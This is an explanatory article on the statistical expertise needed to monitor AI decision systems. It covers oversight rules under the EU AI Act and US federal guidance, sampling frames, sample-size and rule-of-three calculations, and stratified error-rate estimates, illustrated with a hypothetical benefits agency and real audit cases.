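# The expertise needed to monitor AI systems: sampling, finding systematic errors and estimating error rates

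## What an AI monitor does and what the rules require

Monitoring an AI system means finding out how often its outputs are wrong, in which cases and why, and noticing when any of this changes. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use AI systems to make decisions, or to prepare them for staff, in numbers too large for one person to read. An AI monitor is a person whose job includes checking how such a system performs across many decisions, not only approving individual ones. The work uses methods from survey sampling, auditing and industrial quality control, and requires knowledge of the subject the system decides on.

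Approving single outputs is a different job from monitoring. In an invented example, a benefits agency's system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year on housing support, counting both first applications and renewals. Fifty caseworkers approve the decisions before the letters go out. Each handles 20,000 a year, or about 90 per working day at five minutes a case. When an applicant has received a lump sum in arrears, the system wrongly counts it as monthly income and proposes a refusal. This happens 10,000 times a year, so each caseworker sees about one such case a day. A careful caseworker may correct every one without learning that forty-nine colleagues are correcting the same mistake, while a hurried one lets them through. In both cases, nobody at the agency knows how often the system is wrong.

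If caseworkers accept 95% of the system's proposals, the system may be right 95% of the time, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises the question of whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. Counting corrections can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to establish the correct answers for a set of cases independently and compare them with the decisions made.

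### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat this second job separately in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They divide human oversight into at least three layers and illustrate them with an AI tool that analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding.

In the real-time layer, a radiologist checks the tool's output for one patient and corrects the report if it is wrong. In systemic oversight, people look across many patients and make lasting changes by retraining the tool, redesigning it or altering how the hospital uses it. In the example, a senior radiologist audits past decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or the standards that alters the error rate. A governance committee can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. In the compliance layer, people enforce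 legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports.

One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides the tool and also reports an odd pattern has filled two. The arrangement depends on someone receiving that report and taking responsibility for it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

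The layers also differ in whether the cues already exist. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection: overseers look for cues that something is wrong and accumulate evidence until it justifies stepping in. This works only if cues are available and overseers notice them and interpret them correctly. A radiologist finds the cue in the scan. But no single scan can show a safety officer whether the tool misses more bleeds in older patients. Somebody has to select a set of scans, establish the truth about each and count the misses. Producing the cue is therefore a large part of the work in the systemic layer, and it takes skills that good radiologists may not have.

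Systemic oversight, the main subject from here on, includes drawing samples, projecting their results, tracing errors to a common cause and noticing change. Most writing on oversight has a different focus. Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS concentrate on the real-time layer, with good reason, since a person can prevent the harm only before a decision takes effect. A review in December comes too late for the family that the agency wrongly refused in March. But the fifty caseworkers must catch the arrears fault 10,000 times a year, while a monitor who finds it once can have it repaired, so there is a case for having both layers.

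### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The agency is therefore a deployer of a high-risk system.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reprints it in full in a guide for companies. Under its fourth paragraph, providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

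- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it warrants;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

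An overseer can do nearly all of this by looking at a single case. Only the first item clearly involves the systemic layer, because of the word "unexpected". To recognize that an error rate of 3% is unexpected, an overseer has to know that it used to be 1%, which takes two estimates and some idea of how far off each could be.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. The article does not define competence, and its third paragraph preserves deployers' freedom to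 organise their own resources. This flexibility has some merit, because a doctor who supervises an insulin pump needs different abilities from an official who supervises a million benefit decisions.

Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept them for only six months would hold, at any moment, the logs of about 500,000 of its million decisions a year. A monitor who tried in December to sample the whole year would have no records from the spring.

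Article 4, on AI literacy, covers more than high-risk systems and has applied since 2 February 2025. It first required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since 27 July 2026, they need only take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). AI Campus's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still act but do not have to guarantee that each individual reaches a given level. The duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence is separate.

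That separate duty does not apply yet, because the same amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), a few days before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, says the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and 12 months for AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. As of December 2026, the agency already has a duty to support its staff's AI literacy and has about a year to prepare for Article 26.

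### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies have their own rules, with earlier dates. Vought (2025) set them out as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21). The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency bases decisions about benefits on it. A system can still be high-impact even if a person checks each decision.

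As issued on 3 April 2025, the memorandum gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices and required them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. The practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals for affected people, and feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and limited pilot programmes are exempt.

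Vought's memorandum is more specific about monitoring than the European legislation. Agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review, where feasible, and must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its context or data. These requirements fairly describe systemic oversight, but the practice on training covers "operators" rather than the people who do that oversight. Operators must receive periodic training and assessment so that they can interpret and act on the system's output and manage the associated risks. Those are mostly the abilities a caseworker needs when handling a single case. The memorandum leaves each agency to decide who should design the periodic review and what that person must know. None of the seven practices mentions an error rate, a sample size or a qualification in statistics. The definitions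 do include statisticians, in a list of twenty kinds of "AI and AI-enabling" roles that runs from data scientists to attorneys.

### What guidance and draft standards add about skills

The binding rules are brief, but the guidance fills them in for the real-time layer. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding and predates the Omnibus, recommends training on the system's design, monitoring interfaces and governance, followed by an evaluation to check that people have absorbed it. It also proposes a "forced error" mode for test environments. In one example, a system that grants aid to families is made to propose an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right range.

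Under the same guide, officials are to receive information on how accurate the system's predictions have been and how consistently it treats similar families. The guide does not cover how to judge such a figure, for example by checking whether it rests on fifty cases or five thousand. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each high-risk action, even when there are many, and is unenthusiastic about review after the fact. At the benefits agency, following that advice would take about 83,000 hours of work a year and, by itself, leave the error rate unknown.

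The EDPS gives the fullest list of what operators should learn: how the system works and its limits, examples of its failures and how to respond to them, the procedures and tools for intervening, the purpose of the human check, and whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. Operators also need expertise in the subject, such as radiology or finance, when the decisions are hard to judge without it.

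Unusually, the EDPS also discusses sampling. Where the volume is too high to check everything, as in welfare, staff may review a representative subset of the outputs to monitor performance, detect errors and assess fairness. The EDPS acknowledges that this review comes after the decision and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, especially if they affect a small group. Its remedies include representative sampling criteria and "dynamic" sampling rates that bring more scrutiny to risky or low-confidence cases. Both are sensible, but they conflict, because a sample with extra risky cases is no longer representative, and its raw error rate will overstate the system's unless someone weights the results. The passage does not cover this problem, how large a sample should be, or who should know such things.

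The other place to look is technical standards, which are meant to turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still described a single forthcoming standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Under it, providers were to state competency requirements for the deployer's overseers in the instructions for use. That plan has changed. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May the draft of Part 1 was titled only "Logging". Human oversight now has its own draft, Part 3, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened to public comment until 7 October.

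The contents list of Part 3 includes clauses on retrospective review, testing for automation bias and training material for overseers. Only one heading mentions competency, and it concerns the people who manually review matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. By contrast, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is an entire draft standard on the abilities of one occupation.

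One can still read a statistical requirement into the law. If competence must be "necessary" for the task, and the task includes detecting unexpected performance in a million decisions, somebody must be able to estimate an error rate. That seems the better reading for high-volume systems, but it is an inference. An agency that did not make that inference could train, test and authorise all fifty caseworkers in line with the guidance and still employ nobody who could tell whether its system is wrong in 1% of cases or 5%.

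### The basic terms, in one case

To estimate that rate, the monitor must first choose the population, which is the full set of decisions it wants to draw a conclusion about. For the agency, the population might be all 1,000,000 decisions of the year or only the 200,000 refusals, and a result for one does not apply to the other.

To draw a sample, the monitor needs a list of the population, called the sampling frame. The agency's frame would probably be an export from the system's logs. Suppose the logs lack 15,000 decisions from a week when logging failed, and contain others twice because the system ran them again after an update. The missing decisions can't enter the sample, so the result doesn't cover them, however large the sample is. Decisions listed twice have twice the chance of being selected. The monitor can often find such problems by comparing the list with an independent count,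 such as the number of letters sent.

The sampling unit is the item that the monitor draws and judges. It could be a decision, a case file or a person, and the choice can change the error rate. Suppose 30,000 of the agency's million decisions are wrong, and the decisions concern 250,000 households with four decisions each. By decision, the error rate is 3%. A minister who asks how many people the agency got wrong needs the figure by household, which depends on how the errors are spread. If every affected household had all four decisions wrong, the errors affect 7,500 households, which is also 3%. If no household had more than one wrong decision, they affect 30,000 households, or 12%.

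The error rate itself is a simple fraction:

error rate = wrong decisions ÷ all decisions in the population = 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3%

A monitor needs a stated standard for what counts as a wrong decision, including whether a payment that is off by one euro is wrong. Suppose an applicant submits a forged payslip and the system calculates correctly from it. The decision is right if the standard is whether the system applied the rules to the file, but wrong if the standard is whether the household was entitled. Either standard can be appropriate, but a monitor who switches between them from one quarter to the next will report a change that didn't happen.

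An overall error rate of 3% can also hide a large difference between refusals and grants. Suppose 18,000 of the 30,000 errors are wrongful refusals and 12,000 are wrongful grants. Then 9% of the 200,000 refusals are wrong, compared with 1.5% of the 800,000 grants.

To judge a decision, the monitor compares it with a reference label, the answer that the agency treats as correct. An experienced caseworker typically produces this label by deciding the case again from the full file, preferably without having seen the system's answer. For everyday approval, the EDPS similarly suggests that the operator decide before seeing the system's output, so as to expose automation bias. Some decisions involve discretion, such as whether a family's hardship is "exceptional", and two competent people may disagree about them in good faith. For these, the EDPS wants operators to have guidance criteria for what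 counts as a good decision. Even then, the reference label is a human judgment and will sometimes be wrong, so the estimate of the system's errors will need correcting for this.

Lastly, errors can be random or systematic. Random errors, such as a scanner misreading a smudged digit or a document landing in the wrong file, have no shared cause that anyone could fix. A systematic error recurs because of a common cause, such as a wrong rule, missing data or a group that the system serves badly. The arrears fault is systematic. If 12,500 decisions a year involve a lump sum in arrears and the system gets 10,000 of them wrong, the error rate in that slice (a definable subset of cases) is 80%. Among all other decisions it is about 2%. If all 30,000 errors were random, the overall rate would still be 3%, but the agency would have to respond differently. Random errors call for better scanning, more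 checking or an easier way to appeal, whereas in this case correcting one rule would remove a third of the errors.

Random sampling is a way for the monitor to choose cases, and is easy to confuse with random error, which is a way for the system to fail. A random sample picks up both random and systematic errors in proportion to how common they are. Among 1,000 decisions drawn at random from the agency's million, about 30 would be wrong, and about ten of those would involve a payment in arrears. One person reading those 30 side by side has a fair chance of seeing the pattern, which the fifty caseworkers encountered one file at a time.

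## Drawing a random sample of decisions

Before reviewing any cases, the monitor has to decide what the sample is for, which list to draw it from and how to select cases at random. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Statistical Sampling* (2018) divides the sampling process into 13 steps, 11 of which come before the review begins. The office, which audits the US health department, wrote this toolkit for state investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its examples are medical bills, but the steps work much the same way for an AI system's decisions. The office acknowledges that a sample can be valid without these steps, but skipping one usually exposes the sample to a particular mistake.

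### From a question to a list of cases

The monitor writes down the objective before drawing the sample. Suppose the benefits agency draws 457 of its million decisions and only afterwards asks how often refusals are wrong. Refusals make up a fifth of all decisions, so the sample will contain about 91. If 9% of those are wrong, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is too wide to be much use.

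The population has to be defined by time span as well as subject. The toolkit recommends checking whether anything relevant, such as the rules, changed during the period. With an AI system, the obvious change to look for is an update. If the agency's system got 2% of decisions wrong through June and 4% after an update in July, the annual figure of 3% is not the error rate of either version.

Next, the monitor sets out who will judge each decision, which documents they will use and which rules they will follow. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an AI pipeline labelled 19,405 research papers, and a human reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. If the monitor doesn't set the method in advance, reviewers can decide case by case what counts as an error, and they may have reasons to prefer one answer.

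In SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, states reviewed a random sample of their own decisions each year, and the federal government paid bonuses for low error rates. People made these decisions, but the same sampling problem applies to AI systems. *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2015) found that consultants had taught reviewers to give extra scrutiny only to cases that contained an error. In one state, a committee re-examined 53 error cases and reduced or removed the error in 16, cutting the reported rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. This kind of rechecking lowers the reported rate because nobody rechecks the cases marked correct, where errors may have been missed.

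In seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before hiring to the year after. The programme's managers objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors accepted that other factors may have contributed, but attributed the drops mainly to the consultants. The US Department of Agriculture later found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

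The sampling unit has to match the unit that reviewers judge. If the agency's list contains decisions but reviewers judge whole households, a household with four decisions has four times as many chances of entering the sample as a household with one. The sample then over-represents households with complicated lives, whose decisions are probably harder to get right.

The monitor then builds the sampling frame. Under the toolkit's test, an item belongs in the frame if someone reviewing every case would look at it. AI systems' logs often make poor frames because engineers design them to record what the software did, so a case that the software never finished may not appear in them.

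Suppose the agency receives 1,040,000 applications a year, but its system logs only the 1,000,000 on which it reaches a decision. In the other 40,000 cases, the system can't read a document, or the applicant gives up after being asked three times to upload one. If half of these applicants were entitled to support, the agency has failed 20,000 people in addition to making the 30,000 wrong decisions in the log. The failure rate across all applications is then 50,000 ÷ 1,040,000, or 4.8%. Even a perfectly random sample from the log would give an estimate of around 3%, because it would leave out the applications that never reached a decision.

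Utah's agreement to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions is a real case with a similar risk. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI turns patients away with a support address if it can't confirm their identity, match the name on the prescription or read the details. In the long run, physicians are to review a share of "processed renewals". That category may well exclude everyone the AI turned away, including people it should have helped.

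Food-stamp rules deal with part of this problem by requiring two samples, one of active cases and one of negative cases, such as denials. States must also document how they built the frame and submit their sampling plan for approval (Code of Federal Regulations, *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*, 2023).

The monitor also has to find any duplicates before the draw, because a decision listed more than once is more likely to be picked. If the team finds them halfway through the review, deleting the extra rows won't correct the sample. The team has to draw again or ask a statistician whether the results can be adjusted.

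### How many decisions to draw

The most basic design is a simple random sample, in which every item on the list has the same chance of selection, and so does every possible set of items of the chosen size. Other designs divide the list into groups, called strata, and sample from each, or give risky cases a higher chance of selection.

GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes random selection from haphazard selection, such as inspecting only the gas shells nearest to a bunker's entrance. The agency would be selecting haphazardly if it opened only the latest 457 files. These might all come from one week in December, and nobody could calculate the chance that a decision made in March would be selected.

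A random sample can look odd. For example, the 457 decisions might include none from one small town. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists discarding samples that don't look random enough among common misconceptions, because doing so changes the selection probabilities, so they are no longer known. The confidence interval already allows for unusual samples.

The monitor also chooses the confidence level before drawing the sample. The confidence level is the share of repeated samples in which the confidence interval would contain the true value, and most agencies use 90% or 95%. Someone who picks the level after seeing the results can make an estimate look more precise by switching from 95% to 90%.

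The sample size then follows from a short calculation. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the error rates found in repeated samples of n decisions scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. This multiplier is called z, and for 90% confidence it is 1.645. The margin of error d is therefore z × √(p(1−p)/n), and solving for n gives:

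n = z²p(1−p) ÷ d²

Suppose the monitor expects an error rate of about 5% and wants to measure it to within two percentage points at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456.2, rounded up to 457

The margin has the largest effect on the sample size. Halving it from two points to one quadruples the sample from 457 decisions to 1,825. Lowering the confidence level to 90% with a two-point margin only reduces the sample from 457 to 322. The expected error rate is a guess, and if the monitor has no basis for one, the cautious choice is 50%, where p(1−p) is largest. A two-point margin then requires 2,401 decisions. A wrong guess changes the precision of the estimate but doesn't invalidate the sample. If the 457 reviews show an error rate of 8% instead of 5%, the margin is about 2.5 points instead of two.

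RAT-STATS, the inspector general's free sampling program, requires the full width of the interval when the user plans to estimate an error rate. A monitor who wants a margin of two percentage points either way has to enter four. Entering two by mistake would produce a sample about four times as large as necessary.

The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the list. Each randomly drawn decision has a 5% chance of being wrong whether the list contains ten thousand decisions or a billion, so it provides about the same information. The list's size matters only when the sample is a noticeable fraction of it, because fewer decisions then remain unchecked. Statisticians then multiply the margin by the finite-population correction, √((N−n)/(N−1)), where N is the number of decisions on the list and n is the number sampled.

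Drawing the same number of items from a much larger frame reduces precision only slightly. In the toolkit's example, a sample of 100 items from a frame of 1,000 has a precision of plus or minus 9.5%. With a frame of 100 trillion items, it would be plus or minus 10%. The office's own auditors once drew 100 claims from a frame of 623,396. In *Governance by Evidence*, a sample of 1,000 papers from 19,405 has a margin of error of at most 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if the number of papers were unlimited.

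People who commission audits often find it hard to accept that the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of cases drawn, not on their share of the list. When the USDA Office of Inspector General criticised the food-stamp reviews, the programme's managers complained that part of the evidence was 80 cases out of 8,936, less than 1%. The auditors replied that they had drawn the cases at random. The managers would have had a stronger objection if they had complained about the number of cases instead of the percentage. A simple random sample of 80 can be out by about 11 points when the true rate is near 50%, however long the list.

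### The plan, the seed and the awkward cases

Once the sample size is settled, the monitor writes down the sampling plan and dates it. In the toolkit's worked example, investigators of one physician's bills wrote a three-page plan covering the objective, population, frame, unit, design, sample size, source of random numbers and planned calculation. A supervisor, a lawyer and an auditor with sampling experience signed it. Without a dated plan, a monitor who finds an embarrassing error rate can decide that one category of decision was never meant to count, and nobody can prove that it was.

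The plan also sets the number of reviews. In another of the toolkit's examples, a team intends to review 100 claims, finds errors in nine of the first ten and decides to review only 30. Standard formulas assume that the results don't influence the sample size, so stopping early like this can invalidate the estimate. Some methods allow early stopping, but the team has to plan for them.

To draw the sample, the monitor numbers the rows of the frame, has a program generate random numbers and selects the rows with those numbers. The program starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Someone who has the seed, the program and the numbered frame can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody tampered with it. Excel's RAND function doesn't let the user set a seed, so a sample drawn with it can't be reproduced. The monitor should also save a copy of the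 frame, particularly if the system's logs expire after six months.

A seed can also be too easy to guess. In *Statistically Valid Random Sample* (2023), the Alaska Department of Health tells health providers who audit their own claims to enter 1 as the seed. Anyone can reproduce the draw, but a provider can also work out beforehand which rows the program will select, and could arrange the list so that favorable claims fall in those rows. It is safer to freeze the frame first and then let someone outside the team choose the seed, for instance by rolling dice.

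Some sampled cases are difficult to review because the applicant has withdrawn, the file is missing, or the facts are impossible to establish. The HHS Office of Inspector General says not to exclude or replace any item without consulting a statistician, though reviewers naturally want to set these cases aside and take the next one on the list.

Suppose 5 of 40 sampled decisions concern applications that the applicants had withdrawn. The frame probably contains many more, perhaps an eighth of the total. If the monitor drops the five and applies the error rate among the other 35 to the whole frame, the estimated number of errors will include errors in withdrawn applications. The monitor should keep the withdrawn cases in the record so that the calculation can allow for them.

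Missing files are harder to deal with. Suppose the agency samples 457 decisions and finds 20 wrong and 407 right, but can't locate the files for the other 30. Leaving those out gives an error rate of 4.7%. If all 30 were right, the rate would be 4.4%, and if all were wrong, 10.9%. Files may go missing more often in messy cases, so the monitor can't assume that the lost ones resemble the rest. Reporting the range is more honest than drawing 30 replacements, which would restore the sample to 457 but hide the problem.

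According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia's social services department admitted that food-stamp reviewers were instructed to find a reason to "drop" a case from the sample if they couldn't make the decision come out as correct. The department won federal bonuses three years in a row. Its reviewers knew the method was biased and told their supervisors, but they lacked the authority to act on what they knew, and a manager pressured them into using the method.

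GAO assumes that readers of its manual have taken one college course in statistics. It wants them to recognise when sampling would help, know when to call a specialist and be able to work with one, but doesn't expect them to design a sampling plan alone after reading the manual. This level of knowledge seems a fair minimum for an AI monitor who draws simple random samples.

### When reviewers find no errors

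The sample-size formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If reviewers find no errors in 300 decisions, it gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, although the sample can't rule out errors in the other decisions. The monitor can instead calculate the highest true error rate at which finding no errors in 300 decisions would not be surprising.

If a share p of decisions is wrong, one randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, the monitor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

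(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper limit is therefore approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 reviews supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, which at the agency could still mean 10,000 wrong decisions a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no errors. If 300 reviews turn up one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

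In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. It assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample, but in practice they miss some.

Checking several groups at once takes more reviews per group. If the agency wants to state an upper limit on the error rate for each of ten regional offices and be 95% confident that all ten limits hold, it has to divide the 5% risk of being wrong among them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses this method for systems that pick candidates from a large pool. With a risk of 0.5% per office, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3, so a limit of 1% takes about 530 reviews with no errors in each office instead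 of 300.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation, and that analysts should also draw on what they already know. For example, an agency that budgeted for 10,000 appeals because its upper limit was 1% would be treating the worst plausible case as the expected one. Earlier knowledge can also expose a bad review. If the error rate was 3% last year and nobody has changed the system, the chance of finding no errors in 300 reviewed decisions is roughly one in 9,000, so the monitor should suspect that the reviewers missed errors before concluding that the system improved.

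The same arithmetic gives the chance that a sample will contain a particular fault. Suppose a fault affects 1 decision in 1,000, or 1,000 a year at the agency. The chance that a random sample of 500 contains at least one case is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, so the monitor would more likely than not miss it. A sample of about 3,000 decisions would raise the chance to 95%.

Small samples reliably detect only common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people still understand research that AI has automated, and calculates that 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. This holds if 25% of all possible audits would fail and the auditors choose what to audit at random. For a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000, a 99% chance of finding at least one instance would take about 4,600 audits.

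Finding one case in a sample does not mean that anyone will recognise a pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats its audit as reliable at identifying a new type of misbehaviour only if that type appears at least ten times. By that standard, a monitor would need a random sample of about 15,700 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 fault.

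### Why "review 5% of cases" is a poor rule

Contracts and policies often set the amount of review as a percentage. In Utah, physicians are to check every renewal for Doctronic's first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. After that, the agreement requires a monthly review of 5–10% of processed renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes this last phase as random sampling. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that all the work was still in the first phase seven months into the pilot.

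The fixed numbers are easier to defend than the percentage. If physicians found no harmful renewals among 1,000 patients, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% for the rate of harmful renewals, though only for patients like those who signed up early. The precision of a 5% sample depends on how many renewals the service handles. At 200 a month, physicians would review ten, and finding no errors in those ten would be compatible with an error rate of about a quarter. At 100,000 a month, they would review 5,000.

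The table compares a 5% rule with the number of reviews needed to measure an expected error rate of 5% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Decisions on the list | Reviews needed for ±2 points | Reviews under a 5% rule | Approximate margin under the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 314 | 50 | ±5.9 points |
| 10,000 | 437 | 500 | ±1.9 points |
| 200,000 | 456 | 10,000 | ±0.4 points |
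| 1,000,000 | 456 | 50,000 | ±0.2 points |

The rule gives the small office almost no information and the large agency far more precision than it asked for. If deciding a case again from the full file takes half an hour, the agency spends 25,000 hours a year on 50,000 reviews, when the sample it needs would take about 230.

Setting the sample size as a percentage has some advantages. A regulator can write the percentage into a contract before anyone knows how many decisions there will be, and each extra review may catch a decision that would have harmed someone. A sample of 50,000 would also contain about 50 cases of the 1-in-1,000 fault. An agency that wants to find such faults may have good reason to review thousands of decisions, but it should base that number on how rare the fault is. A better rule for the contract would state the error rate to be measured, the margin of error, the confidence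 level and the rarest fault the review has to catch.

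## Sampling when errors are rare

Suppose the agency fixes the arrears fault and several others, so that fewer than 1% of its million decisions are now wrong. A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about eight errors. Reviewers would spend about 500 hours mostly confirming correct decisions, and would find too few errors to learn much about their causes. Monitors therefore review more of the cases where they expect mistakes.

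A monitor can still use one sample to follow both of the EDPS's recommendations, representative sampling and closer scrutiny of risky cases. To do this, the monitor records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

### Why the raw error share misleads

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning model that scores these requests for risk of fraud. An official reviews the riskiest requests and approves or declines them. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so checking every request would be expensive and delay money to honest claimants. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud as a random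 control group. Officials receive both high-risk and control cases but don't know which are which, so they have no reason to check some more carefully than others.

High-risk cases are sampled because they are more likely to contain errors, so their error rate can't be used as the rate for the whole population. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims the Department for Work and Pensions examined in its Targeted Case Review in 2024–25 were incorrect, while the estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit as a whole was 9.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of the money paid out. The 20% also applies only to the kind of claim that the department chose to review.

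Counting the frauds that officials stop doesn't show how many there are in total. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the most senior official at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, says that staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk advances over three years. Schofield could not say precisely how many requests are fraudulent, because the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances. The department infers from its wider fraud figures that it loses between £0 and £60 million a year to fraudulent advances.

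The US tax authority, the IRS, avoids this problem by running two separate audit programmes, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). One audits risky tax returns to collect money. The other audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and the IRS doesn't use the results of the first programme in that estimate. Critics object that random audits burden people who paid the right amount. Henderson and colleagues tested alternatives on past IRS data and found that choosing only the returns with the highest predicted yield produced substantially biased estimates. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

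### Combining two groups

The agency could also run separate programmes, but a single stratified sample costs less. Suppose a risk score flags 20,000 of the million decisions as high-risk. The monitor treats the flagged decisions as one stratum and the other 980,000 as another, then draws a simple random sample from each.

| Stratum | Decisions | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
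|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20,000 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 3,000 |
| Other | 980,000 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 0.79% | 7,900 |

The stratified estimator multiplies each stratum's error rate by that stratum's share of the population and adds the results. If stratum h contains N_h of the N decisions, and reviewers find x_h errors among n_h reviews, then:

estimated error rate = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × (x_h ÷ n_h) = 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.79%

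Each reviewed high-risk decision represents 50 decisions, and each of the other reviewed decisions represents about 1,633. Dividing the 63 errors by the 1,000 reviews without applying these weights would give an error rate of 6.3%, which is eight times too high.

About 62% of the estimated errors are in decisions that the score did not flag, because there are 49 times as many of these as flagged decisions, even though the flagged decisions have an error rate 30 times as high. If caseworkers checked all 20,000 flagged decisions and corrected every mistake, the agency would still send out about 4,900 wrong decisions.

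The estimate of 4,900 rests on three errors. One more error among the 600 would have added 1,633 to the estimated total, whereas one more among the 400 would have added only 50. The standard error of the total, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples, is:

√(Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h)

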